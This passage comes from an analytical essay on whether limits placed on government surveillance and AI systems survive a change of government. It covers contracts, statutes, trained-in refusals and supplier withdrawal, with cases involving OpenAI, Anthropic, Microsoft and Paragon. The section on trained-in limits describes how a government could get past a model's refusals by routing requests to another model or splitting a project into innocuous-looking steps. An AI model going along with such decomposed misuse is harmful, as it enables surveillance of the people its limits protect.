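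All this is more than many new governments do, but it does not publicly settle the main question of whether the Hungarian services still have Pegasus or a similar product, and under what rules Magyar's appointees and their successors would use it. In *A jogállam egy Tisza-kormány alatt is ott kezdődik*, Hüttl (2026) called in July for legal safeguards against political surveillance that would bind the Tisza government too. Hüttl sees the government's promise of self-restraint as a rare chance to write such rules.

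Other countries' experience supports that caution. Choi and Shen-Bayh (2025), in *How Oppositions Turn Authoritarian*, examined more than 40 African elections since 1990 in which an opposition candidate defeated a president who had been weakening democracy. In half the cases, democracy then stagnated or declined further. Choi and Shen-Bayh argue that the winners inherited weak courts, obedient legislatures and captured agencies, which were easier to exploit than to rebuild. The winners had also learned, as victims, which methods of repression worked. After celebrated opposition victories in Malawi and Zambia, the new governments manipulated the courts and prosecuted opponents selectively.

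Half is a high share, but it includes governments that merely failed to improve things, so the share that made things worse is smaller. The study also concerns courts and prosecutors more than spyware, and Hungary has to consider the European Union's courts and money. Still, the study suggests to suppliers that an opposition that has suffered from a surveillance system may misuse it after taking power.

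### Germany's debate before the handover

Most of the governments described so far bought their tools without a particular successor in mind. In eastern Germany, politicians have extended police powers while polls showed who might inherit them. German police answer mainly to the 16 states, so a state's interior minister directly controls what officers do.

On 5 March 2026 the parliament of Saxony-Anhalt passed a new police law. It allows software to analyse police data automatically and find new patterns and connections, according to the Ministerium für Inneres und Sport Sachsen-Anhalt's *Modernisierung des Polizeigesetzes* (2026). It also raised the maximum preventive detention for people suspected of planning a terrorist offence from four days to 35. The interior minister, Tamara Zieschang of the centre-right CDU, argued that police facing ever more data need modern powers to prevent crime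 and protect victims.

Legal experts told the parliament that the Federal Constitutional Court would probably strike down the data-analysis rules, according to *Schlagwort*, a collection of reports by the digital-rights news site netzpolitik.org. The ministry had earlier wanted to use Palantir as an interim solution, but had not settled on a product when the bill left committee.

Six months later, on 6 September, the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) won more than 43% of the vote in the state. The state's domestic intelligence service lists the party's local branch under right-wing extremism in its annual report. According to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Was eine AfD-Regierung in Sachsen-Anhalt bedeuten würde* (2026), the state parliament is due to vote on 8 December on whether to make the AfD's Ulrich Siegmund premier, which would give the party its first state government.

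Attention turned quickly to the interior ministry. Trapp (2026), in *Eine bundesweite Gefahr*, asked the police-law scholar Markus Thiel what a state executive could do without a majority in parliament. Inherited powers matter most in that case, because a minority government would have trouble passing its own surveillance law but could use the one its opponents passed in March.

The other states and the federal government have been preparing. *Alternative für Deutschland*, a report on news.de, describes plans that range from withholding intelligence to federal coercion, a constitutional power that no German government has used. The police forces' new shared data store keeps each force's records in a separate area, which should make it easier for the other forces to withhold theirs. None of these measures would remove the records Saxony-Anhalt's police already hold, or any software they buy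 to analyse them.

In neighbouring Thuringia, campaigners argued before the law passed that future governments would inherit the powers it created. The bill would let police analyse behaviour on camera, search the internet for faces and voices, and merge data from different sources. Digitalcourage (2026), a digital-rights group, told the state parliament in May that it was reckless to create such tools while the AfD stood at 39% in the polls. It warned that a far-right government could use the new powers to put electronic tags on climate activists, or to identify people in their holiday photos on Instagram.

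The group also doubts that the tools work. It points out that a system in Mannheim has been in training since 2018, and that the police there could not name a case in which it had helped an investigation. This doubt weakens the first warning a little, though a government willing to accuse the wrong people could still use a poor tool. A better objection to the warning is that an AfD majority could pass its own law and buy its own software. Refusing to build the tools now would then only delay such a government, perhaps by a year or two.

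The AfD and its opponents each fear the other's use of these systems. The AfD has reason to worry because the intelligence services watch it. In March, its members of the federal parliament asked the government about those services' possible use of Palantir's software (Möller, Janich and colleagues, 2026, *Möglicher Einsatz der Datenanalyse-Software Palantir „Gotham"*).

A change of leader may alter little when the party stays the same, as in Baden-Württemberg. The Greens there had let the police use Palantir's software in a deal with the CDU, reportedly in exchange for a larger national park in the Black Forest. In a ballot in July 2026, an overwhelming majority of the party's members in the state called for the contract to end immediately, but the government of the new state premier, Cem Özdemir, also a Green, kept it. Switzerland avoided the problem by assessing the software's risks first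 and deciding not to buy it.

The argument's first premise, that capabilities outlast governments, holds up well in these cases. Before signing, a supplier can use contracts and budgets to predict whether a capability will persist, but not whether it will be misused. Bolsonaro's officials used an inherited tool against their opponents within months, while Magyar's have so far been investigating their predecessors' conduct. In Poland and Hungary, the danger from the start was the government that bought the tools, rather than a successor.

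## Why limits on use may not last

A supplier that fears a bad successor government can still sell safely if the limits on its system will also bind that successor. Limits can come from an agency's policy, a president's order, the supplier's contract, a statute, the constitution or the model's training. These limits differ in who can remove them, how long removal takes, and whether anyone outside the government would notice in time to object. The comparison below covers the United States.

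| Limit | Who can change it | How fast | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency policy | The agency's leadership | Days, or months if a court demands reasons | Often only staff |
| Executive order | The president | One day | Everyone if the president revokes it; few people if agencies stop applying it |
| Contract | Both parties together; the government can usually also cancel | Weeks to months | The parties, since outsiders seldom see the text |
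| Statute | Congress and the president; courts and government lawyers by interpretation | Months to years; an interpretation can change in a day | Everyone for an amendment, perhaps nobody for a secret interpretation |
| Constitutional right | Two-thirds of Congress and three-quarters of the states; the Supreme Court by interpretation | Years or decades | Everyone, though people under secret surveillance may not know they have a claim |
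| Behaviour trained into a model | The developer, or anyone able to retrain the weights; the government can also change models | Minutes if another approved model is ready, otherwise months | Users, who would see fewer refusals |

### Policies and executive orders

Joe Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government, among other requirements. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, less than 15 months after it was signed. Some of its effects survived. In April 2025, Trump's budget office replaced the Biden-era rules on how agencies use AI but still required agencies to test and assess their riskiest systems. A supplier could not have known in 2023 which parts would last.

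An order can also lose its effect while it remains in force. In March 2023 Biden issued an order restricting federal agencies' use of commercial spyware that threatened national security or that foreign governments had abused. ICE signed a $2 million contract in September 2024 with Paragon, an Israeli company whose spyware can read encrypted messages on a phone. The White House paused the contract within weeks to check it against the order. ICE lifted the pause at the end of August 2025, although Trump had not revoked the order. A procurement record made the change public.

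Somebody also has to check that agencies obey the limits. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counter-terrorism surveillance, has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left one. The board could no longer issue official reports, although Congress had not changed the law that created it. It had also lacked a quorum from early 2017 until late 2018.

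The Pentagon's internal checks on AI lapsed with less publicity. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that the Pentagon's council on responsible AI has no charter and held no meetings between late 2024 and August 2025. By February 2026 the Pentagon had filled only three of its ten responsible-AI positions, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The council stopped meeting while Biden was still president, so oversight can weaken through neglect before any successor acts against it.

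Some executive limits last for decades. Ronald Reagan's 1981 order on intelligence, Executive Order 12333, has stayed in force, with amendments, under every later president. It restricts spying on Americans, but it is also the agencies' main authority for spying abroad, so a president who revoked it would need to replace it. A limit probably lasts longer when it comes with powers that the executive wants to keep. ICE's policy against using Medicaid data, which gave the agency nothing in return, survived Trump's first term but not his second.

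### OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon

A supplier has a say in limits set by contract, because the government cannot change the terms alone. The most discussed example is OpenAI's agreement of 27 February 2026 with the Pentagon, now officially the Department of War. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) rules out three uses of its technology: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI published extracts and said they refer to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today". It said the Pentagon would still have to meet the current standards if those laws or policies changed, which would bind later governments to the rules of 2026.

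The extracts do not obviously achieve this. They allow the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes". They forbid it to direct autonomous weapons independently, but only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon writes Department policy, so if a later secretary drops the requirement and no law or regulation imposes one, the prohibition no longer covers anything. An unconditional ban on autonomous weapons without human control would not have this gap.

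Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argued in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that "lawful" in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon means lawful when the Pentagon uses the system. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, had said online that the company meant the law at the time of signing. But one party's intention matters little if the wording it agreed to supports the other reading.

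OpenAI's best textual evidence is that the contract cites a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons by its date, 25 January 2023. There is little reason to include a date unless a particular version matters. Howard and Versweyveld answer that the sentence citing the directive only describes it and does not make it a term of the contract. Even if OpenAI is right, the sentence requires the Pentagon to test autonomous systems before deploying them but does not prohibit their use.

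Their closest precedent is *United States v. Winstar*, a 1996 Supreme Court case. During the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising them favourable accounting rules. In 1989 Congress abolished those rules, which ruined some of the merged banks. The banks had agreed to obey "all applicable statutes", and Howard and Versweyveld read the decision as confirming that this included later ones. Congress was therefore free to change the rules. However, the Court held that the government had broken its promise and owed the banks damages.

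Damages can make up a bank's losses, but they would do little for a supplier worried about misuse, because money cannot undo surveillance. OpenAI might not even have a financial loss to claim, since a government that used its model more would presumably pay it more.

The sovereign acts doctrine can rule out damages too. It separates the government's role as a buyer from its role as a lawmaker, so the government does not owe its contractors damages merely because a law passed for the public at large disrupts their contracts. For example, if Congress banned a dangerous chemical, a company with an order to supply it to an army base could not claim the lost sale as a breach. The doctrine did not protect the government in *Winstar*, where the leading opinion reasoned that the 1989 law largely served to release the government from its own promises.

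A freezing clause is meant to avoid the problem by stating that only the law in force at signing governs the contract. Such clauses appear mainly in agreements between governments and foreign investors, who fear new taxes or regulations. Howard and Versweyveld argue that nobody would need freezing clauses if "applicable law" already meant the law on the day of signing. They also doubt that a court would enforce one against the US government. OpenAI's extracts contain no freezing clause.

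They are probably right about the wording, but several of their precedents prove less than they suggest. In one, a railroad promised in 1871 to let two injured passengers travel free for life. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the Supreme Court let the railroad stop honouring the promise. That law forbade what the contract required, whereas a supplier worried about successor governments fears a later law that permits what the contract forbids. The Pentagon could keep a promise not to use a model for a newly legal purpose without breaking any law, just as a tenant can agree not to keep a dog in a city where dogs are legal. The promise would not stop Congress from legislating, and the Pentagon could use another company's model for that purpose. A contractual limit can therefore outlast a change in the law if it names the forbidden use directly instead of defining it by what the law forbids.

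### The surveillance amendment

OpenAI came closer to doing this on 2 March, when it announced an amendment that Howard and Versweyveld do not discuss. It provides that, consistent with applicable laws, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". In the amendment, the Pentagon also states that it understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of those people, including with personal data bought from companies.

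The reference to bought data is the strongest sign that the objection does not apply to the amendment. American law lets agencies buy a great deal of personal data without a warrant, so the two sides seem to have agreed to forbid something that is often legal. A limit that is already stricter than the law should not weaken if the law becomes more permissive.

The Pentagon could still argue the opposite, that "consistent with applicable laws" means the clause forbids only surveillance that those laws forbid. On that reading, if a statute were loosened, the contract would allow more surveillance too. But the second sentence would then be almost redundant, and courts usually try to give every sentence some effect. OpenAI probably has the better argument, though other parts of the contract could change the answer.

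The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a larger loophole, which a later government could use without changing any law. When the NSA targets foreigners abroad, it also collects messages that Americans exchange with them. The agencies call this collection incidental, and have later searched it for particular Americans. Officials could similarly give a model a large set of records about both foreigners and Americans, and say they never intended to monitor the Americans. The published sentences do not define "surveillance", "tracking" or "monitoring", so the Pentagon could also argue that a single search is none of these.

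OpenAI also says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. This kind of limit is useful because the government would need the supplier's consent to remove it. It is also easier to check than intentions. However, OpenAI paraphrased this commitment and did not publish the clause behind it.

A supplier can enforce a limit only if it learns of a breach and can respond. OpenAI expects to detect breaches because it runs the model in the cloud, and it says it could terminate the contract if the government violated the terms. Standard federal contracts usually require a supplier to keep working while a dispute is pending, so OpenAI's freedom to leave depends on terms it has not published. People under government surveillance are not parties to the contract and could rarely enforce it.

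Contracts also come up for renewal. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. A supplier that wants stricter limits now has to negotiate against that standing order. A government may also seek new terms soon after it starts using a system. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" only six months after it began using Claude Gov. Hegseth was in charge throughout, so the Pentagon turned against the limits without a change in leadership.

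### Exclusion for keeping limits

Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer because it refused to drop its last two limits on use, and on 25 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld its exclusion as a supply chain risk. The case arose under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines such a risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to deny or disrupt its use.

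Two of the three D.C. Circuit judges held that restrictions trained into a model can count as manipulation. They accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. The majority also pointed to a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad, which news reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about that use. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that the company's chief executive, Dario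 Amodei, had told the Pentagon he had no objection.

The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional arguments. It found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for publicly supporting AI regulation. It also held that Anthropic had a fair chance to respond, although only after it was excluded.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" covers only deceptive and subversive acts because it appears in the statute alongside words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously". In her view, Congress did not mean the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

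Henderson's warning also applies to later governments, because every future secretary will have the same power. The ruling does not force a supplier to remove its limits, but it makes keeping them more expensive. The designation also bars the Pentagon's contractors from using the company as a subcontractor on covered work, so a supplier can lose business beyond its own contract.

A month earlier, the California court had struck down a designation made under a different statute, section 3252. That law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin held that it covers covert acts, "not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with her reading of section 3252's narrower definition. The courts disagreed about motive, since Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its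 speech. But she noted that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier, and neither court held that a government must keep a supplier whose limits it dislikes.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full D.C. Circuit. According to Bot Mutiny, the company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with Lin's decision. The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. A win for Anthropic would make it safer for suppliers to insist on limits, but the Pentagon could still decline to buy from them.

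Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, argues that a company embedded in military systems should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations", and that officials who answer to voters should set the terms of war. This is a serious objection to durable private limits, because a limit strong enough to restrain a bad successor also restrains a good one. The objection is much weaker against limits set by statute, because elected legislators pass statutes and can repeal them.

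### Limits trained into the model

Training is the only limit in the comparison that works without anyone enforcing it. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks outright, such as making biological weapons. It also trains Claude on a written "constitution" of principles that include respect for privacy and political freedom. A new president cannot revoke this training by decree, so a copy that is not retrained would refuse the same requests after an inauguration as before it.

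The government might try to force a developer to remove limits on use. In February 2026, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. He chose instead to exclude Anthropic as a supplier, which left open whether the act could compel a company to retrain a model.

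A government can also exclude a model more easily when it has alternatives. Trained-in limits last through a change of government only if the new government keeps the model that has them, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling lets it discard a model because of those limits. The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude, so a successor that inherited a single model might face its refusals for about that long. Now that the Pentagon has several models approved and connected, it could send a refused request to another one within minutes, and the people the refusal was meant to protect would probably never hear of it.

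Refusals also depend on what the model can infer about a task. Correcting errors in a list of addresses looks the same to the model whether an agency plans to send vaccination letters or make arrests. A successor government could divide an objectionable project into ordinary-looking steps and use the model for each one. Limits trained into a model are therefore more reliable against requests that are dangerous in themselves, such as requests for instructions for making a weapon, than against routine government work put to a new purpose.

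### Limits that have lasted

Statutes have a much better record. The Privacy Act was 52 years old when a judge relied on it to stop the expansion of SAVE. The modern limits on sharing tax records, which date from 1976, helped keep ICE from getting most of the addresses it wanted, although poor matching also explains much of the shortfall. Unlawful disclosure of tax records is a crime, so an IRS official has a personal reason to refuse an improper request. These laws have restrained a government that was trying to get data, which is a harder test than remaining in force under governments that never challenged them.

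Statutory limits have also failed, sometimes without being repealed. In 2006 the secret court that oversees foreign-intelligence surveillance approved the collection of phone records on almost everyone in the United States, under a law that allowed collection only of records "relevant" to an investigation. The public did not learn of the court's interpretation until 2013. Congress suspended census confidentiality in wartime, and the Medicaid statute required sharing that officials had promised would not happen.

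Constitutional rights are the hardest limits to repeal, but they cover less than a supplier might hope. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, but since the 1970s courts have generally held that it does not protect information people give to banks or phone companies. The Supreme Court made an exception in 2018 for long-term records of a mobile phone's location. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans", and that existing law does not address this change. If he is right, a government could obey the Constitution and still do much of what Anthropic wanted to prevent.

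Court orders also restrain governments, though imperfectly. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had obeyed its first order in Anthropic's favour for more than five months, while refusing to accept a permanent one. Despite another order against sharing certain Medicaid data with ICE, health officials twice sent a file by mistake. Orders can also restrict only what the law already forbids. Lin could block the penalties on Anthropic but could not make the Pentagon keep using Claude or accept its limits.

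A rough calculation can test the claim that capabilities outlast limits. Suppose a limit has a yearly chance m of lapsing, and the agency has a yearly chance r of giving up the restricted function. The chance that the limit lapses first is m/(m+r). The surveillance platforms that agencies kept across several governments suggest an r of about 4%. ICE's Medicaid policy lasted about 12 years, which suggests an m of 8% and a 67% chance that such a policy lapses first. The tax law has lasted 50 years without repeal. If we estimate m as 1/(n+2) for a law that has lasted n years, m is about 2%, and the chance that the law lapses first is 33%.

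Each value of m rests on one case, so the numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that limits as a group do not always lapse before capabilities. The calculation also assumes that limits lapse at random, whereas a government that wants to misuse a system will deliberately attack whatever limits stand in its way. A supplier should therefore ask how long a limit would delay such a government. An agency policy or executive order might delay it for days or months. A contract or a trained-in refusal might delay it for the months it takes to bring in another supplier, or not at all if another is already installed. A statute that courts enforce can delay it for years, which may be long enough for voters to remove the government.

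## What a supplier can withdraw

When limits on use fail, a supplier can still try to withdraw the system. In the earlier worked example, supplying a government was better than refusing only if withdrawal worked more than 24% of the time, and better than waiting only if it worked more than 60% of the time. How reliably withdrawal works depends mostly on how much the system relies on the supplier. A cloud service needs constant access to the supplier's computers, but a delivered copy of a model can run without the supplier, who can then only refuse further help or go to court.

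### Ending a cloud service

A supplier that runs a model as a cloud service can cancel a government's access within minutes, but the government keeps its records, its software and everything the model has already produced. A government that expects a cut-off can stockpile results, for example by having the model summarize every file on its opponents. Those summaries would stay useful long after the account closed.

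OpenAI says it designed its February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon to keep this kind of control. It provides its models only through the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as computers aboard drones. It also runs the classifiers, smaller programs that check how customers use a model, and can update them itself. OpenAI could therefore make a partial withdrawal by blocking one kind of request and leaving the rest of the service running. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the government's staff.

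The design has gaps when it comes to successor governments. OpenAI says it can end the contract if the government violates the terms, so it would have no such ground against a worse government that kept to them. The government also grants the security clearances and can revoke them, which could shut OpenAI's staff out of their own system on a classified cloud.

A government has good reasons to resist such a design, because it cannot know that the supplier will use the switch only against abuses. A dispute over money, a new owner or pressure from the supplier's home country could also lead the supplier to cut off a well-behaved government, perhaps during a war. The Pentagon feared remote interference even from Anthropic, which says it has no kill switch for delivered models. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, expects that if companies often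 cut off security agencies, the agencies may stop relying on private suppliers, especially foreign ones. Using the switch therefore makes later customers less willing to accept one.

### Microsoft and the Israeli intercepts

Microsoft cut off part of its service to Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, in September 2025. Since 2022 the unit had reportedly used Microsoft's Azure cloud to store Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Its own computers could not hold an entire population's calls, according to intelligence sources Berger cites. The *Guardian* and the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine revealed the arrangement on 6 August. Microsoft announced a review on 15 August and disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services on 25 September.

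The unit needed much less time than that. The *Guardian*'s sources, quoted by the German research group Informationsstelle Militarisierung (2025), said the unit moved the calls out of a Dutch data centre in early August, within days of the article. The collection was as large as 8,000 terabytes. The sources said the unit planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented. Military officials told Israeli media that the unit had backed up its data and that the cut-off did not harm its operations.

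That account now looks slightly too optimistic. *EVIDENCE AT RISK*, published by The Yeshiva World in October 2026, reports on court filings in an American prosecution. They include a document in which the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, says that Israeli authorities have been unable to reach some original recordings since September 2025 because Microsoft blocked access. The recordings concern a man accused of taking part in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The unit apparently saved most of what it wanted, but the cut-off also affected evidence for an ordinary criminal trial. If the data did go to Amazon, another American company gained the power to withdraw its services.

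Microsoft had hosted the calls for about three years before it learned what they were from the *Guardian*. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith told employees that the company had examined its own financial records and messages but not the customer's content, because its privacy commitments prohibited that. He credited the *Guardian*'s sources with knowing things the company could not find out. According to The Decoder, the outside investigation that followed did not examine the military data either. Customers want this privacy, but it keeps a supplier from noticing misuse. Classifiers are one way around the problem, because they can check requests without an employee reading them.

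The delay limits how much harm the supplier can prevent. Suppose a bad government does its harm evenly over a five-year term and the supplier cuts it off after three years. The supplier then prevents at most 40% of the harm, even if the government finds no replacement. With the other numbers from the earlier example, supplying would be worth 4 units, which is better than refusing but worse than the 9 units from waiting.

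Microsoft has since tried to shorten the delay. In June 2026 it promised stricter checks before signing national security contracts. It also promised periodic reviews of whether customers obey its rules, especially under "new political circumstances", according to Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy*. Any supplier could apply the argument about successors simply by holding such a review after each change of government.

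### Orders to keep supplying

A government can also compel a supplier to keep supplying. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and to fill them before other orders. Wilfully disobeying is a crime. In January 2001, on the last full day of his presidency, Bill Clinton used the act to make gas companies keep supplying a nearly bankrupt Californian utility. His successor, George W. Bush, inherited the order and extended it for about two weeks.

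An order to keep an AI service running would resemble that case. It would be a more ordinary use of the act than forcing a developer to retrain a model, as Pete Hegseth threatened to do with Claude. The rules under the act let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, which arguably includes a retrained model. A company that had recently been providing the service could not make that argument. It could sue, but would probably have to keep the service running in the meantime.

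Israel had no similar power over an American company's computers in the Netherlands. A supplier can therefore probably cut off a foreign government more easily than its own, although its own government might intervene in that case too. Berger suggests that American lawmakers could consider giving the federal government a say in such decisions.

### Refusing updates and parts

If the government has its own copy of a model, the supplier can refuse to send new versions, and the copy will become outdated over months or years. A government can prepare for this by demanding new versions early and securing the right to modify them. In an older example, Venezuela kept its American fighter jets for years without the supplier's support, but struggled to keep them flying.

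The United States agreed in May 1982 to sell Venezuela 24 F-16s and delivered them between 1983 and 1985, according to TWZ's *The Unlikely Saga Of Venezuela's F-16s*. The US government considered Venezuela's president at the time, Luis Herrera Campins, democratic and moderate, according to Breaking Defense's *While the US military grabbed Maduro, where was Venezuela's air force?* (2026). In November 1992 officers loyal to Hugo Chávez attempted a coup, and F-16 pilots who sided with the elected government shot down at least three aircraft. Chávez became president in 1999 and inherited the F-16s.

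Venezuela's supply of F-16 parts became uncertain before any formal ban. In 2005 Chávez accused Washington of withholding spares and threatened to give the jets to Cuba or China. American officials replied that a shipment, including cartridges for ejector seats, had just arrived (Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Officials Say Parts for F-16s Were Sent*). The same year, the United States made Israel freeze a $100 million contract to upgrade the jets (The Forward's *U.S. Nixes Israel-Venezuela Arms Deal*). Israel had agreed to seek American approval for work on American-made weapons.

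The United States formally banned arms sales to Venezuela on 15 May 2006. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Bars Future Arms Sales to Venezuela*, exporters could still fill existing contracts and send up to 24 shipments of spare parts a year, each worth less than $500, for a total under $12,000. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2006) advised its clients that the restrictions also covered technical data, services and transfers through other countries.

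The readiness figures are patchy:

- In 2005, after three crashes, six of the remaining 21 jets were fully mission-capable. This comes from The Venezuela Reader's *The Bush Administration Blocked Venezuela's Purchase of F-16 Fighter Parts from Israel* (2025), a blog that relies on the news site Venezuelanalysis, so it is the weakest of these numbers.
- In late 2024 four were active, by a FlightGlobal count that TWZ quotes.
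- In 2025 barely half a dozen were in service, by estimates in Zona Militar.
- In January 2026 up to six single-seat fighters, presumably F-16s, could fly with limited weapons, an analyst told Breaking Defense.

These counts measure different things, since a jet can fly without being fully ready for combat. Each is between a sixth and a quarter of the original fleet. If the 2005 figure is right, much of the decline in readiness happened before the formal ban, so the ban cannot have caused all of it.

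Venezuela kept its remaining F-16s flying with black-market parts and probably by stripping other jets. It also fitted them with Israeli missiles and targeting equipment. Russia delivered 24 Su-30 fighters, which were more capable, as replacements between 2006 and 2008. In September 2025, 19 years after the ban, two F-16s flew past an American destroyer, but the jets were of little use against a modern opponent. When American forces captured Nicolás Maduro the following January, US officials mentioned no resistance in the air. Surprise and a shortage of trained pilots probably explain this as much as the missing parts do.

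On 18 November 2026, Venezuela's acting president, Delcy Rodríguez, and Hegseth announced that Venezuela and the United States would resume military cooperation, including help with equipment, after a 21-year break (Chaparro Rincón (2026), in *Venezuela y Estados Unidos reanudan la cooperación militar rota por Hugo Chávez*). Hegseth was making his first visit since the raid (Armas, Sequera and Stewart (2026), in *Hegseth, in Caracas, announces US-Venezuela military partnership agreement*).

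An AI developer would have a weaker hold than the United States had over Venezuela, because a model's weights do not wear out as jet parts do. The chips that run the model do fail, so a chipmaker's refusal to sell replacements would be more like withholding jet parts. Washington could also stop Israel from helping, but a developer cannot stop a rival from selling to a government it has cut off. That government would also have less reason to guard the supplier's secrets. Chávez apparently never carried out his threat to give jets away, but a model would be much easier to give away because the government could send a copy and keep its own.

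### Withdrawing engineers

Suppliers often place engineers inside an agency to connect the system to its databases, repair faults and adapt it to new tasks, and can recall these engineers in a day. The system usually keeps running until something around it changes, such as a database format or a security requirement. A simple search tool might work for years without expert help, but a platform that draws on dozens of databases could start to fail within weeks.

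When a supplier recalls its engineers from an agency, it also loses much of its ability to learn how the agency uses its system. If those engineers were its only employees with clearances, it may never learn what happened after they left. A supplier that recalls them because it suspects misuse therefore makes that misuse harder to confirm.

An agency can prepare for the loss of a supplier's engineers by having its own staff or another contractor learn the work in advance. It can also offer the engineers jobs, since they already have clearances and know the system. Venezuela hired outsiders for its F-16s before the ban. Egozi reported in *Caracas discussing with IAI the maintenance and upgrade of ageing aircraft* that a Belgian company had strengthened the airframes and Samsung had overhauled the engines. Compelling the supplier is less useful, because an order that binds a company does not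 stop its employees from resigning.

### Letting a licence expire

A licence is permission to use a product, often for a year or a few years at a time. A supplier can decline to renew it without accusing anyone of a breach, and an election is an obvious time to do so. When a licence expires, some software shuts down because it requires a valid key, while other software keeps running even though the customer has lost the legal right to use it.

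Withdrawing a spyware licence is unusually effective because phone makers keep fixing the flaws that spyware exploits. Without new methods from the supplier, the customer's tool soon works on fewer and fewer phones. Poland reportedly lost Pegasus this way before Donald Tusk took office.

Paragon, the Israeli spyware company that also sells to ICE, had ended its relationship with Italy's intelligence agencies by 7 February 2025, according to SOFX's *Paragon Solutions Terminates Contract with Italy Amid Spyware Misuse Allegations* (2025). This followed allegations that someone had used its product, Graphite, against Italian journalists and activists. In June an Italian parliamentary committee, Copasir, acknowledged that the government had used Graphite against two activists, Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia. It could not determine who had targeted Francesco Cancellato, editor of the news site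 Fanpage, according to Citizen Lab's *Graphite Caught*.

Accounts differ on who ended the contract. Paragon said it did, after the authorities declined its offer of a way to check whether anyone had used its system against Cancellato. Copasir said the agencies first suspended the contract and then decided to end it, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. The government called the termination mutual, according to TechNadu's *Spyware Maker Paragon Cuts Ties with Italian Government Amid Graphite Scandal*. If Paragon's account is accurate, a supplier enforced its terms against a democratic government. The case is much weaker evidence of a supplier's power if Copasir is right and the agencies dropped a tool that had become an embarrassment.

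The two sides do agree that Paragon wanted to check the system's logs and that Italy refused. Italian intelligence considered the check invasive and its results unverifiable, and did not want a private foreign company to see confidential data (Il Sole 24 Ore). That is a reasonable position for a spy agency, but it left Paragon to choose between accepting its customer's word and leaving. Ending the contract did not establish who had targeted Cancellato, and it could not recover anything Graphite's users had already copied from people's phones.

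Expiry is less effective for an AI model on a government's own computers, because the model does not depend on flaws that somebody else is fixing. The supplier can add a date check, but on an isolated network the government controls the clock and the machine. The government's engineers could probably remove the check, though doing so might breach the contract.

### Suing over a delivered copy

If the government keeps using a copy without permission, the supplier can sue for breach of contract or copyright infringement. American law makes this a poor way to take the copy back. When the federal government infringes a copyright, the owner can only sue for money in a special court, which cannot order the government to stop. Copyright may not even protect weights, since a computer calculates them and no human writes them.

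Damages can also be small. A German company, Bitmanagement Software, sued after the US Navy copied its 3D-graphics program onto more than 400,000 computers. Six years later, in 2022, the court awarded it $154,400. The Navy had bought licences, and the dispute was about how many copies they covered, so a clearer breach might cost the government more. An agency that considered a model important would still be happy to pay such an amount, and the case would probably continue after the government that caused it had left office.

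A contract can require the agency to destroy its copies when the contract ends. The supplier would then face the same problem states had with Medicaid data, when ICE could not promise that it had found every copy of a file. Secrecy makes this worse because the supplier cannot search a classified network, and the government may refuse to discuss the network in court.

### Chips that need a renewed licence

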